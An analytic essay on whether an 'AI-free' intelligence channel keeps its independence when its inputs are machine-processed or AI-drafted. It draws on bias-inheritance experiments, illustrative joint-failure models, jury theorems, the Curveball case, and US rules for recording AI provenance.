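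In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who worked alone misjudged an average of 0.7 of the ten difficult pictures, while those with the AI misjudged 2.2. In a second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, the researchers removed the AI partway through. People who had received its advice misjudged 35 percent of the difficult pictures while they had it and still misjudged 18 percent afterward. People who never had the AI misjudged 6 percent in the first part and 5 percent in the second.

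The error also spread to new cases. The researchers added pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer and which the AI had never classified. People who had worked with the AI were more likely to classify these in the direction of its mistake (effect size 0.37).

In the third experiment, with 197 people, practicing without AI first offered no protection. People who began alone misjudged 7 percent of the difficult pictures, then 37 percent once the AI started advising them. Those who began with the AI misjudged 37 percent with it and 33 percent after it was gone. About four-fifths of the participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so people can evidently notice that a tool is sometimes wrong without knowing which of their own answers it has affected.

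A follow-up by Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that people followed fewer bad recommendations when told the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time than when told it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced the errors people carried over. But in the last experiment, people who had AI support and a warning still made more errors than people without AI.

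Williams-Ceci and colleagues found no such benefit. Warning participants about the assistant's bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The results may differ because people who distrust advice about a tissue sample can recount the cells, but have nothing comparable to check when they distrust a suggestion about the death penalty. Warnings should therefore help an intelligence author more with a date or a quotation than with an adversary's intentions.

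In the 2023 experiments, the unaided trials came straight after the assisted ones, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. If it lasted for weeks, an analyst who transferred from the AI-assisted channel to the AI-free one could bring along habits picked up from a model, even without using the tool again.

### Readers who never use the tool

The participants in these experiments used AI themselves, while the analyst working without AI only reads what AI users have written. There is little evidence about readers in her position, and none of it comes from intelligence work.

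In the closest experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) concealed where the answers came from. They showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but an initial set of 50 people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A model trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

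New participants then judged groups of faces, saw another answer for each group, and could change their own. Some saw the model's answers and others saw people's. The researchers told half of the participants the true source and the rest a false one, with 50 people in each condition.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers from baseline |
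|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The last column counts only answers participants gave before seeing the other answer for the same faces, so it reflects a learned habit, not copying. The second row is closest to the AI-free analyst's situation. People who thought the answers came from another person changed their own to match about half as often as those who knew they came from AI, but they still picked up some of the model's bias.

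AI-drafted reports could influence an analyst more or less than the model influenced participants in the experiment. The other person in the experiment was a stranger, and an analyst would probably give more weight to a respected colleague. But the participants saw the model's answers unedited and hundreds of times, while an analyst sees text that an author has corrected.

Merely seeing AI output can also change people's judgments. In a further experiment with 100 people, Glickman and Sharot briefly showed participants what they knew were AI-generated portraits of financial managers, 85 percent of whom were white men. When participants then had to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs, they chose the white man 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent before they saw the portraits. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

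Reading AI text seems to influence people less than writing with AI does. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that, in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, AI writing suggestions shifted people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did. If this holds for intelligence work, AI influences the colleague who drafts with it more than it influences the analyst who reads his report.

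*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies a different effect on readers, which is how AI assistance changes the way they perceive a writer and the writer's opinions. The AI-free analyst relies on such perceptions when she treats a colleague's wording as a guide to what he believes and how firmly. If he kept the model's "likely" without thinking about it, she will mistake the word for his considered estimate.

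AI's influence can also make people more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they answered before seeing its estimate. An AI-free channel that reads good AI-assisted reports may become more accurate too, but it would also become less independent, since its judgments would increasingly resemble those it is supposed to check.

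### What the author's review can catch

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that a named analyst remains responsible for every report. The analyst knows the subject and can reject anything the model writes, and a reviewer and other offices examine the finished report. Senior analysts have long edited drafts by junior colleagues, who also bring their own framing, and nobody concludes that the resulting report is merely the junior's opinion.

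This kind of review works well for errors that someone can check against a source. The brigade analyst could confirm the fuel deliveries, and he would have caught an invented quotation or a wrong date if he had looked. He could also lower a confidence level that the evidence didn't support. People with firm views of their own also seem to resist an AI's suggestions more. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions.

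Review is less likely to catch a missing explanation than a false statement. Nothing in the draft was false, so checking each sentence would not have led the author to consider the barracks. The informant's remark was among his nine items, but he would have had to reread them with another hypothesis in mind. The reviewer and the other offices were even less likely to find the explanation if they received only the draft and its cited sources.

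Ordinary review can therefore change the mix of errors that readers receive. Suppose that 60 drafts each have one wrong fact and 40 others are each missing one explanation. If review catches 90 percent of the wrong facts and 10 percent of the missing explanations, 6 wrong facts and 36 missing explanations remain. Review has removed 58 of the 100 flaws, but missing explanations have risen from 40 percent of the flaws to 86 percent. A reader who spot-checks the facts in these reports will find few mistakes and may trust the judgments more than she should.

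Expertise doesn't guarantee protection against biased AI output. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier study by Adam and colleagues in which an algorithm's biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies. Officers could also have less time to check each draft. Defense One reports that Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, which could give them more drafts to review.

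Before opening the drafting tool, an author could write down his judgment and the alternatives he has considered. This wouldn't fully protect him, since Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first and still absorbed the model's bias over many rounds. But it would record what he thought beforehand, so if the exercise appears only in the later version, his reviewer can ask what evidence supports it.

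An agency could also measure how much its drafting tool changes reports. For a random sample of reports, a second analyst would write a key judgment from the same evidence, without using AI or seeing the draft. This analyst would need all nine items, including the ones the report doesn't cite. Because analysts often disagree even without AI, the agency would also need a comparison group of reports that people had drafted without it. If the second analysts raised explanations missing from the report much more often for the AI-drafted reports than for the comparison group, the tool would probably be narrowing what authors consider.

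## How much independence remains when inputs are shared

A leader with two assessments needs to know how often both will be wrong at once. That depends on what the two channels share, and they can share some things but not others.

### Four kinds of independence

Two channels have independence of evidence if a mistake in one channel's version of an item doesn't appear in the other's. This is true when they use different items, or when different people or systems have processed the same item for each. They have independence of selection if the items each receives were chosen separately. They have independence of framing if each channel's analysts formed their own questions, hypotheses and terms, and independence of reasoning if each channel's analysts worked out for themselves what their items imply.

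The table applies these to the four routes. It assumes that the same systems process inputs for both channels and that the AI-free analysts obey a ban on AI tools. The entries are inferences from how each route works, because nobody appears to have measured these losses in a working agency.

| Route | Evidence | Selection | Framing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation and transcription | Lost, unless a linguist returns to the original | Kept, unless triage relies on the translations | Partly lost through word choice | Kept |
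| Triage | Kept for the items that arrive | Lost | Partly lost, since a missing item can't suggest a hypothesis | Kept |
| AI-summarized or AI-written open sources | Lost, unless analysts find originals that people wrote | Lost, unless they search for themselves | Partly lost | Kept |
| Reports drafted with AI | Lost for facts taken from the report | Lost for the evidence the report cites | Mostly lost | Partly lost, since a conclusion comes with the facts |

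The ban directly protects reasoning and some of the framing. Its protection of reasoning is incomplete, because people in the bias-inheritance experiments continued to show a model's bias when they answered without its help.

Keeping the two groups from talking to each other doesn't solve the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Independent Opinions?* that people's opinions can be statistically dependent even when nobody influences anybody else, because they have all seen the same evidence.

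### How often both channels fail

A simple model shows how much this matters. Every number in it is illustrative, because no agency has published the rates it would need.

Suppose the question has two possible answers, such as whether the missile brigade will deploy. With probability *q*, a shared upstream error misleads both channels. When there is no such error, the AI-assisted channel is wrong with probability *a* and the AI-free channel with probability *b*, each independently of the other. The probability that both are wrong is

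*q* + (1 − *q*)*ab*.

Let *q* be 5 percent, and let *a* and *b* each be 10 percent. Each channel is then wrong 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5 percent of the time, and both are wrong 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95 percent of the time. If the channels had the same error rate but were fully independent, both would be wrong only 0.145², or 2.1 percent, of the time. A leader who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of joint failure almost threefold.

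The correlation between the two channels' errors is (0.0595 − 0.145²) / (0.145 × 0.855), or about 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent channels, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of channels and *ρ* is their average error correlation. The two channels are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Four channels with the same inputs would be equivalent to about 2.1, and adding more could never raise the effective number above 1/*ρ*, or about 3.2.

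Better analysts can't reduce joint failure below *q*. If the AI-free analysts made no mistakes of their own, *b* would be zero, but both channels would still fail together 5 percent of the time. Perfect reasoning in both channels would not lower that rate. Halving *q* without improving the analysts would help more, cutting joint failure to about 3.5 percent.

This floor depends on a shared error always misleading both channels. If the AI-free analysts saw through half of the shared errors and then answered correctly, joint failure would also be about 3.5 percent. They might catch a mistranslation that conflicts with what they know about the brigade. If triage discarded an intercept, they would have to notice from other evidence that something was missing.

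### What separate inputs would buy

An agency could instead give the AI-free channel separate inputs that no model has processed. The channel would avoid the shared errors but would probably have less to read, since people can translate and sort only a small part of what an agency collects. Suppose the AI-free channel is now wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the AI-assisted channel.

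| | Shared inputs | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted channel is wrong | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| AI-free channel is wrong | 14.5% | 20% |
| Both are wrong | 5.95% | 2.9% |
| The channels disagree | 17.1% | 28.7% |
| Both are wrong, when they agree | 7.2% | 4.1% |

Giving the AI-free channel separate inputs halves the risk of joint failure, but it makes that channel less accurate and raises the rate of disagreement from about one question in six to more than one in four. Over 1,000 questions, the AI-assisted channel would be wrong on 145. The AI-free channel would disagree with about 86 of those wrong answers if it shared inputs, and with 116 if its inputs were separate. It would also wrongly dispute about 86 correct answers with shared inputs and 171 with separate ones. Separation would therefore catch 30 more mistakes but raise 85 more false alarms.

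That might be a good trade-off if a mistake could start a war and rechecking after a false alarm takes an hour, but it looks worse if the leader has only an hour to decide.

The joint failure rate is also a poor target by itself, because with these numbers a separate channel could be wrong 41 percent of the time and still match the shared channel's joint failure rate. Its answers would be barely better than coin tosses, and a leader would soon learn to ignore them. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a general tension between voters' independence and their competence. Here it arises because the material that makes the AI-free analysts better informed also exposes them to the other channel's errors.

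The benefit of separation depends heavily on *q*. The next table changes *q* and keeps the other assumptions.

| Shared error rate (*q*) | Both wrong, shared inputs | Both wrong, separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 3.8% |

If *q* is below about 1.2 percent, separate inputs would make joint failure slightly more common, because having less evidence would cause more joint failures than avoiding shared errors would prevent. An agency can't tell whether a quarantine would help unless it knows roughly how large its *q* is.

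### Whether different models would be enough

A cheaper option is to process each channel's inputs with a different model. Tests of models that judge text suggest this would restore some independence, though less than one would expect from the number of models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

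Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem. Its ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Two models that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore reduced the correlation between errors in that test but left much of it in place.

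Both studies tested judgments about text, so the correlations may not apply to translation or triage. Newer models have also replaced several of those Kohli tested. But if two translation models' errors were as correlated as those in the studies, using a different model in each channel would lower *q* without making it negligible.

### Why analysis can't restore what processing removed

The floor in the model reflects a general result in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *X* be what the brigade will do, *Y* the recording of the intercepted call, *Z* its machine translation, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ the two channels' assessments. If both channels learn about *X* only through *Z*, then

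*I*(*X*; *W*₁, *W*₂) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Here *I*(*X*; *Z*) is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *X*. In words, each step of processing can lose information about what the brigade will do but can't add any. The two assessments together therefore can't contain more information about it than the translation they share, and the same limit applies to any number of assessments based on that translation.

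Experienced analysts rarely meet the condition that the channels learn about *X* only through *Z*. One of them may know that the brigade never deploys without its bridging company, which is still in barracks. She didn't learn this from the call, and the inequality limits only what she can learn from the call. Such knowledge could let an analyst detect a shared error, so an AI-free channel gains more from people with their own knowledge of a subject than from people who merely reason well.

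The inequality also concerns how much information an item contains, which differs from how much a given reader can use. The recording contains at least as much information as the translation, but an analyst who doesn't know the dialect can't use it. The same limit applies when a human linguist produces *Z*.

### Advisers who never speak to each other

Much of the formal work on shared errors started from voting. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters choose between two answers, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. This result is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. For example, if each voter is right only 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 100,000 is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

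Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reject the assumption of independence, and their main example closely resembles a pair of intelligence channels. At the end of 2007, a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating. The economists still tend to err together because they all read the same figures, which may make banks look healthier than they are, and may interpret them with the same mistaken theory. Even bad weather that gave them all headaches would make their errors more alike.

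Dietrich and Spiekermann repair the theorem by holding these common causes fixed. Given the same figures, theory and weather, any remaining mistakes are the economists' own and can be independent. A problem is easy if the facts and common causes make each economist more likely to be right than wrong, and difficult if they make each more likely to be wrong, as misleading bank figures do. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right about easy problems and almost certain to be wrong about difficult ones.

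The group's accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems that are easy. If 80 percent are easy and the rest are difficult, a very large panel is right 80 percent of the time. A shared upstream error turns an otherwise easy problem into a difficult one. With the illustrative *q* of 5 percent, a majority vote of AI-free analysts could be right at most 95 percent of the time, however many analysts voted.

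Adding people can even make a group less likely to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that half the problems are easy, with each adviser 99 percent likely to be right, and half are slightly difficult, with each 49 percent likely to be right. A single adviser is right 74 percent of the time, but the majority in a very large group is right only about half the time, because it nearly always gets the difficult problems wrong. For their theorem, they rule this out by assuming that advisers face easy problems at least as often as comparably difficult ones. Under that assumption, larger groups do better than small ones, though they never become infallible.

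### Counting one source twice

The leader who receives the two assessments can make matters worse by combining them incorrectly. Suppose she initially sees a 20 percent chance that the brigade will deploy, or odds of 1 to 4. Both channels have the intercepted call, which triples the odds. The AI-assisted channel also has a satellite image that doubles them, and the AI-free channel has an informant's report that doubles them. Each channel arrives at odds of 6 to 4, or 60 percent.

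If the three items are independent, they should multiply the odds by 3 × 2 × 2, giving 12 to 4, or 75 percent. If the leader treats the two assessments as separate evidence, she counts the call twice. She multiplies the odds by six for each assessment and gets 36 to 4, or 90 percent. If the call was mistranslated and means nothing, the other two items give 4 to 4, or 50 percent.

Engineers who build sensor networks call this error "data incest." According to *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014), it occurs when one participant's information reaches another by two paths and the recipient counts it twice. This causes overconfidence, which can spread. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) warns that a network that fails to account for common information eventually produces beliefs that are overconfident and wrong.

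The remedy is to remove the common part once. In the example, the leader would divide 36 by 3, the factor contributed by the call. To do this, she has to know that both assessments rely on the call and how much weight each channel gave it. Exact methods for sensor networks likewise have to track where every piece of information came from, which becomes cumbersome when a network has many connections.

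Double counting from shared inputs can't always be removed exactly. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives an example in which a fifth participant receives estimates from a third and a fourth, both of which already include estimates from the first two. The fifth can remove the double counting by adding the two later estimates and subtracting the two earlier ones, but it can't do this exactly without access to the second participant's original estimate. A leader who has two finished reports but no list of the intercepts behind them faces much the same problem.

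### Curveball

American intelligence on Iraq's supposed biological weapons shows how this can happen without AI. An Iraqi refugee, later identified by CBS News as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq had built mobile biological weapons plants. The BND passed his account to the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency, which gave it to other American agencies under the code name Curveball.

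Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, a collection of declassified records, reports that Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, that the Germans translated this into German, and that it was then translated back into English. The CIA worked from the Defense Intelligence Agency's translations. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, refused to give the CIA the transcripts or let its officers meet him.

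The Defense Intelligence Agency issued almost 100 reports from this one man between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, concluded that Iraq had mobile plants and credited the information to multiple sources. The other human sources had supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that one of them was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another withdrew his story in 2003.

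On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that an eyewitness account of mobile weapons plants in Iraq "has been corroborated by other sources". Powell had spent days checking the speech at CIA headquarters because he wanted to use only authentic material. Inspectors found none of the plants after the invasion, and in 2004 the CIA formally declared that the eyewitness, known as Curveball, had fabricated his reports.

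Some of the apparent corroboration came from Curveball himself. A CIA memorandum from December 2002 gave several reasons to believe him, including that American contractors had reproduced the design he described and found that it worked. This showed that such a plant could exist, but it was no evidence that Iraq had one. After the invasion, coalition forces captured two trailers. Curveball looked at photographs of them and pointed out parts that he said resembled those in the plants. Inspectors later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

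The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that Curveball also affected assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the presidential commission that investigated the case in 2005. A reader who compared those assessments with the ones on biological weapons could have seen a pattern that was only the result of his influence on both.

Officials close to the case made the same mistake as outsiders. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans told the commission he had assumed the claim had other sources. He said he could not imagine that Curveball was the only important one.

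The analogy with AI has limits. Curveball was lying, whereas a translation model has no stake in the war. Analysts also had evidence against him that they might have used if they had reasoned better. In 2001, two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took. Analysts set this aside, and some suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

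### The case that the label is empty

One can argue that the AI-free label is meaningless because much of an analyst's judgment lies in deciding what a message means and which messages matter. If models have already done both, the analyst merely draws a conclusion that the material suggests. The label may then do harm, because a leader who believes it will treat agreement between the two channels as stronger evidence than it is. In the illustrative model, she would expect both channels to fail at once 2.1 percent of the time, when the true rate was 5.95 percent.

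Published arguments for this view of an AI-free intelligence channel are hard to find. The closest, Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), is about targeting. It considers AI agents, built on large language models, that would combine battlefield data. Such an agent might compare drone video of four vehicles, a patrol's report of a small convoy and an intercepted request for fuel, and decide that the discrepancy is significant. It could then direct other sensors to look for more. Davidovic argues that when an agent takes over this initiative and interpretation, human judgment in that part of the process becomes ineffectual.

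She limits this argument to certain agents in lethal operations and accepts that other uses may leave people in control. A model that translates one call doesn't choose what to investigate next, so her argument applies weakly to it. It applies more strongly to a system that selects items, reconciles contradictions and gives analysts a finished account. By her reasoning, analysts in an AI-free channel who started from such an account would have little left to judge.

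### The case for a second reading of the same evidence

Defenders of an AI-free channel can accept that shared inputs reduce its independence and still want to keep it. In the illustrative model, an AI-free channel with shared inputs disagrees with the AI-assisted channel on 59 percent of the AI-assisted channel's mistakes. A single channel is wrong 14.5 percent of the time, but when the two agree, they are wrong 7.2 percent of the time. The risk of error is therefore about half as large when they agree, though readers might expect a larger reduction from a channel labeled "AI-free".

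The benefit is greatest where the AI-assisted channel's mistakes come from its own tools. If a drafting model leads an author to overlook the condemned barracks, a group that starts from the same nine items but doesn't see the draft has a fair chance of considering the barracks.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem formally supports this position, since it shows that larger groups can outperform small ones even when common causes influence their members' judgments. They wrote about voting, not intelligence channels. They also argue that education matters more once we no longer expect crowds to be infallible. Training could similarly help an AI-free channel, because an analyst who has learned how translation models fail may find a previously difficult problem easy.

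The Curveball case also offers some support for the idea that people who share inputs can still judge them independently. Margaret Henoch, a CIA operations manager, distrusted reports that the agency's weapons analysts considered reliable. She had extra information, including a German official's private doubts, but she also reasoned differently about facts that both sides knew, such as that nobody at the CIA had been able to question Curveball. Her objections did not keep his claims out of Powell's speech, so a dissenting group is of little use unless someone with authority acts on its objections.

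The benefit is probably smaller than the model predicts, because the model treats the two channels' errors as independent whenever their inputs are sound. People who read the same ambiguous text often misread it in the same way. Kohli estimated that ten human readers of the sentence pairs were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, depending on the collection. Ten analysts from one agency, with the same training and history of mistakes, might be equivalent to fewer.

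### The case that AI changes only the degree

A third view is that no analytic channel has ever been independent in the sense that critics of AI demand. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as leaders delegating their observation and interpretation to others. Analysts also rely on linguists, case officers and other agencies. Two human channels could read the same bad translation in 1964 or the same liar's reports in 2002, yet nobody concluded that a second opinion was worthless.

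People also removed information long before models did. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that finished reports omit the alternative hypotheses and source biases an analyst considered. It proposes using AI to record that material, so in its account AI could make shared assumptions easier to find. Human handlers can also distort a source as badly as any summary. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior BND officials said that their source had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, and that American officials repeatedly exaggerated what he said.

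These works support the premises of the third view, but none of them draws its conclusion about AI-free channels. The risk depends on whether the same person or machine processed the inputs for both channels. The conclusion is right that using a person instead of a machine doesn't in itself change the risk. If two linguists each mistranslate 5 percent of calls and err independently, both will mistranslate the same call 0.25 percent of the time. If one linguist serves both channels, a mistake reaches both on 5 percent of calls, as it would with one model that had the same error rate.

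AI can still greatly change how much independence remains, because one cheap model can replace dozens of linguists whose translations would have varied. Kohli's human readers were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent judges as the models were. That comparison favors people, though, because the right answer for each pair was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen, so an error that most people shared would have counted as correct.

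### What would separate the three views

An agency could test these views by having three teams answer the same questions about past events with known outcomes. An AI-assisted team and an AI-free team would work from the same model-processed inputs, while a second AI-free team would use inputs prepared by a separate group of linguists and sorters. In a further comparison, a single group of people would process the inputs for both an AI-assisted and an AI-free team.

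If the AI-free team with model-processed inputs caught almost none of the AI-assisted team's mistakes, calling it "AI-free" would mean very little. If it caught around half, a second reading would clearly be worth having. The third view would gain support if the teams shared mistakes about as often when one group of people had processed all their inputs as when models had.

Such a test would need about 700 questions for each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between joint failure rates of 5.95 and 2.9 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. No agency has 700 past crises to draw on, so most of the questions would have to be about smaller events, such as whether a given unit moved in a given week.

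## Recording AI processing along the reporting chain

An agency can keep AI-processed material away from a group of analysts only if it knows which material that is. A machine's translation may look like a linguist's, and an intercept looks the same whether a model or a person selected it. Each item therefore needs a provenance record showing where it came from and what people and models did to it. Leaders also need this record to avoid counting an intercept twice when both channels used it.

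### What American analysts have to cite

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the basic rule in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive usually called ICD 206. It requires analysts to add an endnote whenever they name a source in the text, and whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on one. The endnote identifies who issued the source, when, and how to find it. Because endnotes already connect sources to particular judgments, they are a natural place for agencies to attach a provenance record.

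Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis". For an analyst who doesn't know Persian, that may well be the English translation. Her endnote then leads readers to the translation, and they may never learn that a model produced it.

Analysts also have to describe a source's quality where it bears on a judgment. The directive suggests factors to mention in this source descriptor, including the source's accuracy, age, access, motives and possible bias. It doesn't list translation or selection by a model. The closest factor is "technical elements of collection", which seems to fit a weak radio signal better than a translation model. These factors are only suggestions, so an analyst could add that a machine had translated an intercept. But she has to take her descriptors of secret sources from the original reports and explain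 any substantial change. If the listening post left the translation model out of its report, she has no wording about it to copy.

Endnotes also cover only part of what analysts read. ICD 206 allows extra references for background, but not solely to show how widely the author searched. If a press digest gives an analyst her first idea about the missile brigade, and she then finds better evidence and cites that instead, the digest has shaped her report without appearing in it.

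The rule is weakest in a crisis. An agency that can't produce full sourcing in time may issue the report without it, as long as it reissues a complete version as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. In a similar crisis, analysts in an AI-free channel could receive their most important reports with incomplete endnotes and get the complete versions after leaders had acted.

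### The rules for AI in open sources

ODNI added citation rules for AI in ICS 206-01, a standard dated December 2, 2024. It covers publicly available information, such as news articles, commercially available information, such as data that companies sell, and intelligence derived from either. Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told the outlet that the standard applies to all-source analysis as well as specialized open-source reports.

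The standard treats an AI tool as a source. According to Pangea Research, which explains it for investigators outside government, analysts have to give enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, an independent checklist based on the standard, lists the details:

- the name of the tool or system
- its measured performance, such as precision and recall
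- where its training data came from
- the model's version and relevant settings

For generative AI, the prompt also matters, because a reader who sees it can tell whether the author asked a neutral or a leading question. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example, which names an invented platform and quotes the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history.

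Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser on open sources, expected analysts to rely increasingly on a model's inferences, judgments and scores. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, he said the new standard lets analysts cite these outputs and explain how the system produced them. A recorded recall rate would still need some caution, since it may not hold for a brigade that has changed its habits.

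Under the standard, if the provider isn't the original source of the data, the citation should also state who created or owns the data, where to find it, and what changes anyone made. This should cover a company that machine-translates foreign social media posts and resells them, provided the company discloses the translation. It offers little help with a news site that secretly uses a model to write its articles.

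Pangea Research explains that a full assessment must describe the quality of its sources, while a daily press summary mainly has to identify them. Internal research files don't need formal citations. An AI-written press digest could easily fall into one of the categories with lighter sourcing requirements, even though it is one of the AI products that an unaided analyst is most likely to read.

### Whether any rule covers intercepts

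ICS 206-01 covers only open and commercial sources, so it doesn't apply to an intercepted call. The nearest equivalent for secret material is ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, which the director of national intelligence signed on January 17, 2025. It requires agencies to tell recipients when the data they get was "produced or substantially influenced" by the agencies' AI, and suggests a watermark as one way to do this. The wording doesn't exclude intercepts, so a machine-translated call should normally arrive with a notice.

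The notice doesn't have to include the model's name or a description of what the model did. Agencies can also omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. That exception could matter a great deal for intercepts, because the name of a model for an obscure dialect might reveal whose calls NSA can hear.

"Substantially influenced" is also open to interpretation, because the directive doesn't define it. An agency could reasonably decide that a model hasn't influenced the data if it selects a call without changing a word, in which case triage would never trigger a notice. A broader reading would require a notice for almost every finished report, because a model would have processed some of the material behind it. The directive also exempts most uses of AI that is free to the public, if agencies use it unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

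Other parts of ICD 505 are more useful for a provenance record. They require agencies to keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable, and to enter their models in a searchable registry. An endnote could then cite a model's registry entry instead of describing the model at length. ODNI's chief AI officer decides what the entries contain.

There is little sign of a newer rule. In mid-2026, FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, which covers directives that have become public, still listed the 2015 text as the current ICD 206 and listed no later directive on sourcing. The agencies could have guidance that goes further but is classified. The existing rules could also change, since ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* carries a notice that the agencies' policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

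### The label on NGA's machine-made products

NGA, the agency behind Maven's object-detection models, already marks some of its AI products. In 2025, its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency put a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around every AI-generated product. GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, largely from satellite and aerial images. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that he wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so they could ask further questions. He suggested that no other American agency routinely used such a label.

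The label has a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the matrix from information in the product itself, so nobody has to remember to do it. This is good evidence that an agency can mark processing automatically, at least when one system handles the whole job.

But Whitworth presented the label as being for products that were "100 percent machine-generated", and many products are mixed. If Maven picks one image out of thousands and an imagery analyst then writes about the trucks in it, the product is not entirely machine-generated. The matrix might be able to show Maven's part, but Whitworth didn't say that NGA used it for such cases.

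He also didn't describe a rule for later reports. Suppose an analyst at another agency cites a labeled image. Her endnote has to name NGA as the publisher, but ICD 206 doesn't require her to repeat the label. An AI-free analyst who reads her report could see an ordinary endnote and assume that a person had counted the trucks.

### How marks spread from source to report

Taint tracking is a computer security method for following data through many steps. A program marks data from a source it doesn't trust, such as text that a stranger typed into a web form, and also marks anything it computes from that data. The program can then stop before it uses marked data for something risky, such as a database command.

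Secrecy markings work in a similar way. Under ICD 505, if an agency's model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, the model's output takes the highest classification of any of that data, unless existing guidance supports a different marking. An agency could pass on AI marks too, so that a report carries the marks of everything it draws on.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst uses five sources to write about a brigade. A model selected an intercepted call, and a linguist translated it from the recording. A model translated an email from an account that linguists monitor in full. A model wrote a press digest, and a colleague used a model to draft a report on the brigade's past exercises. The fifth source is a cable from a military attaché who drove past the barracks and counted trucks.

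| Judgment | Source | Inherited marks |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks have gathered at the barracks | Attaché's cable | None |
| Fuel will arrive by Friday | Intercepted call | Selection |
| The brigade will then move to its launch sites | Email and colleague's report | Translation, drafting |
| Local officials expect road closures | Press digest | Summary |

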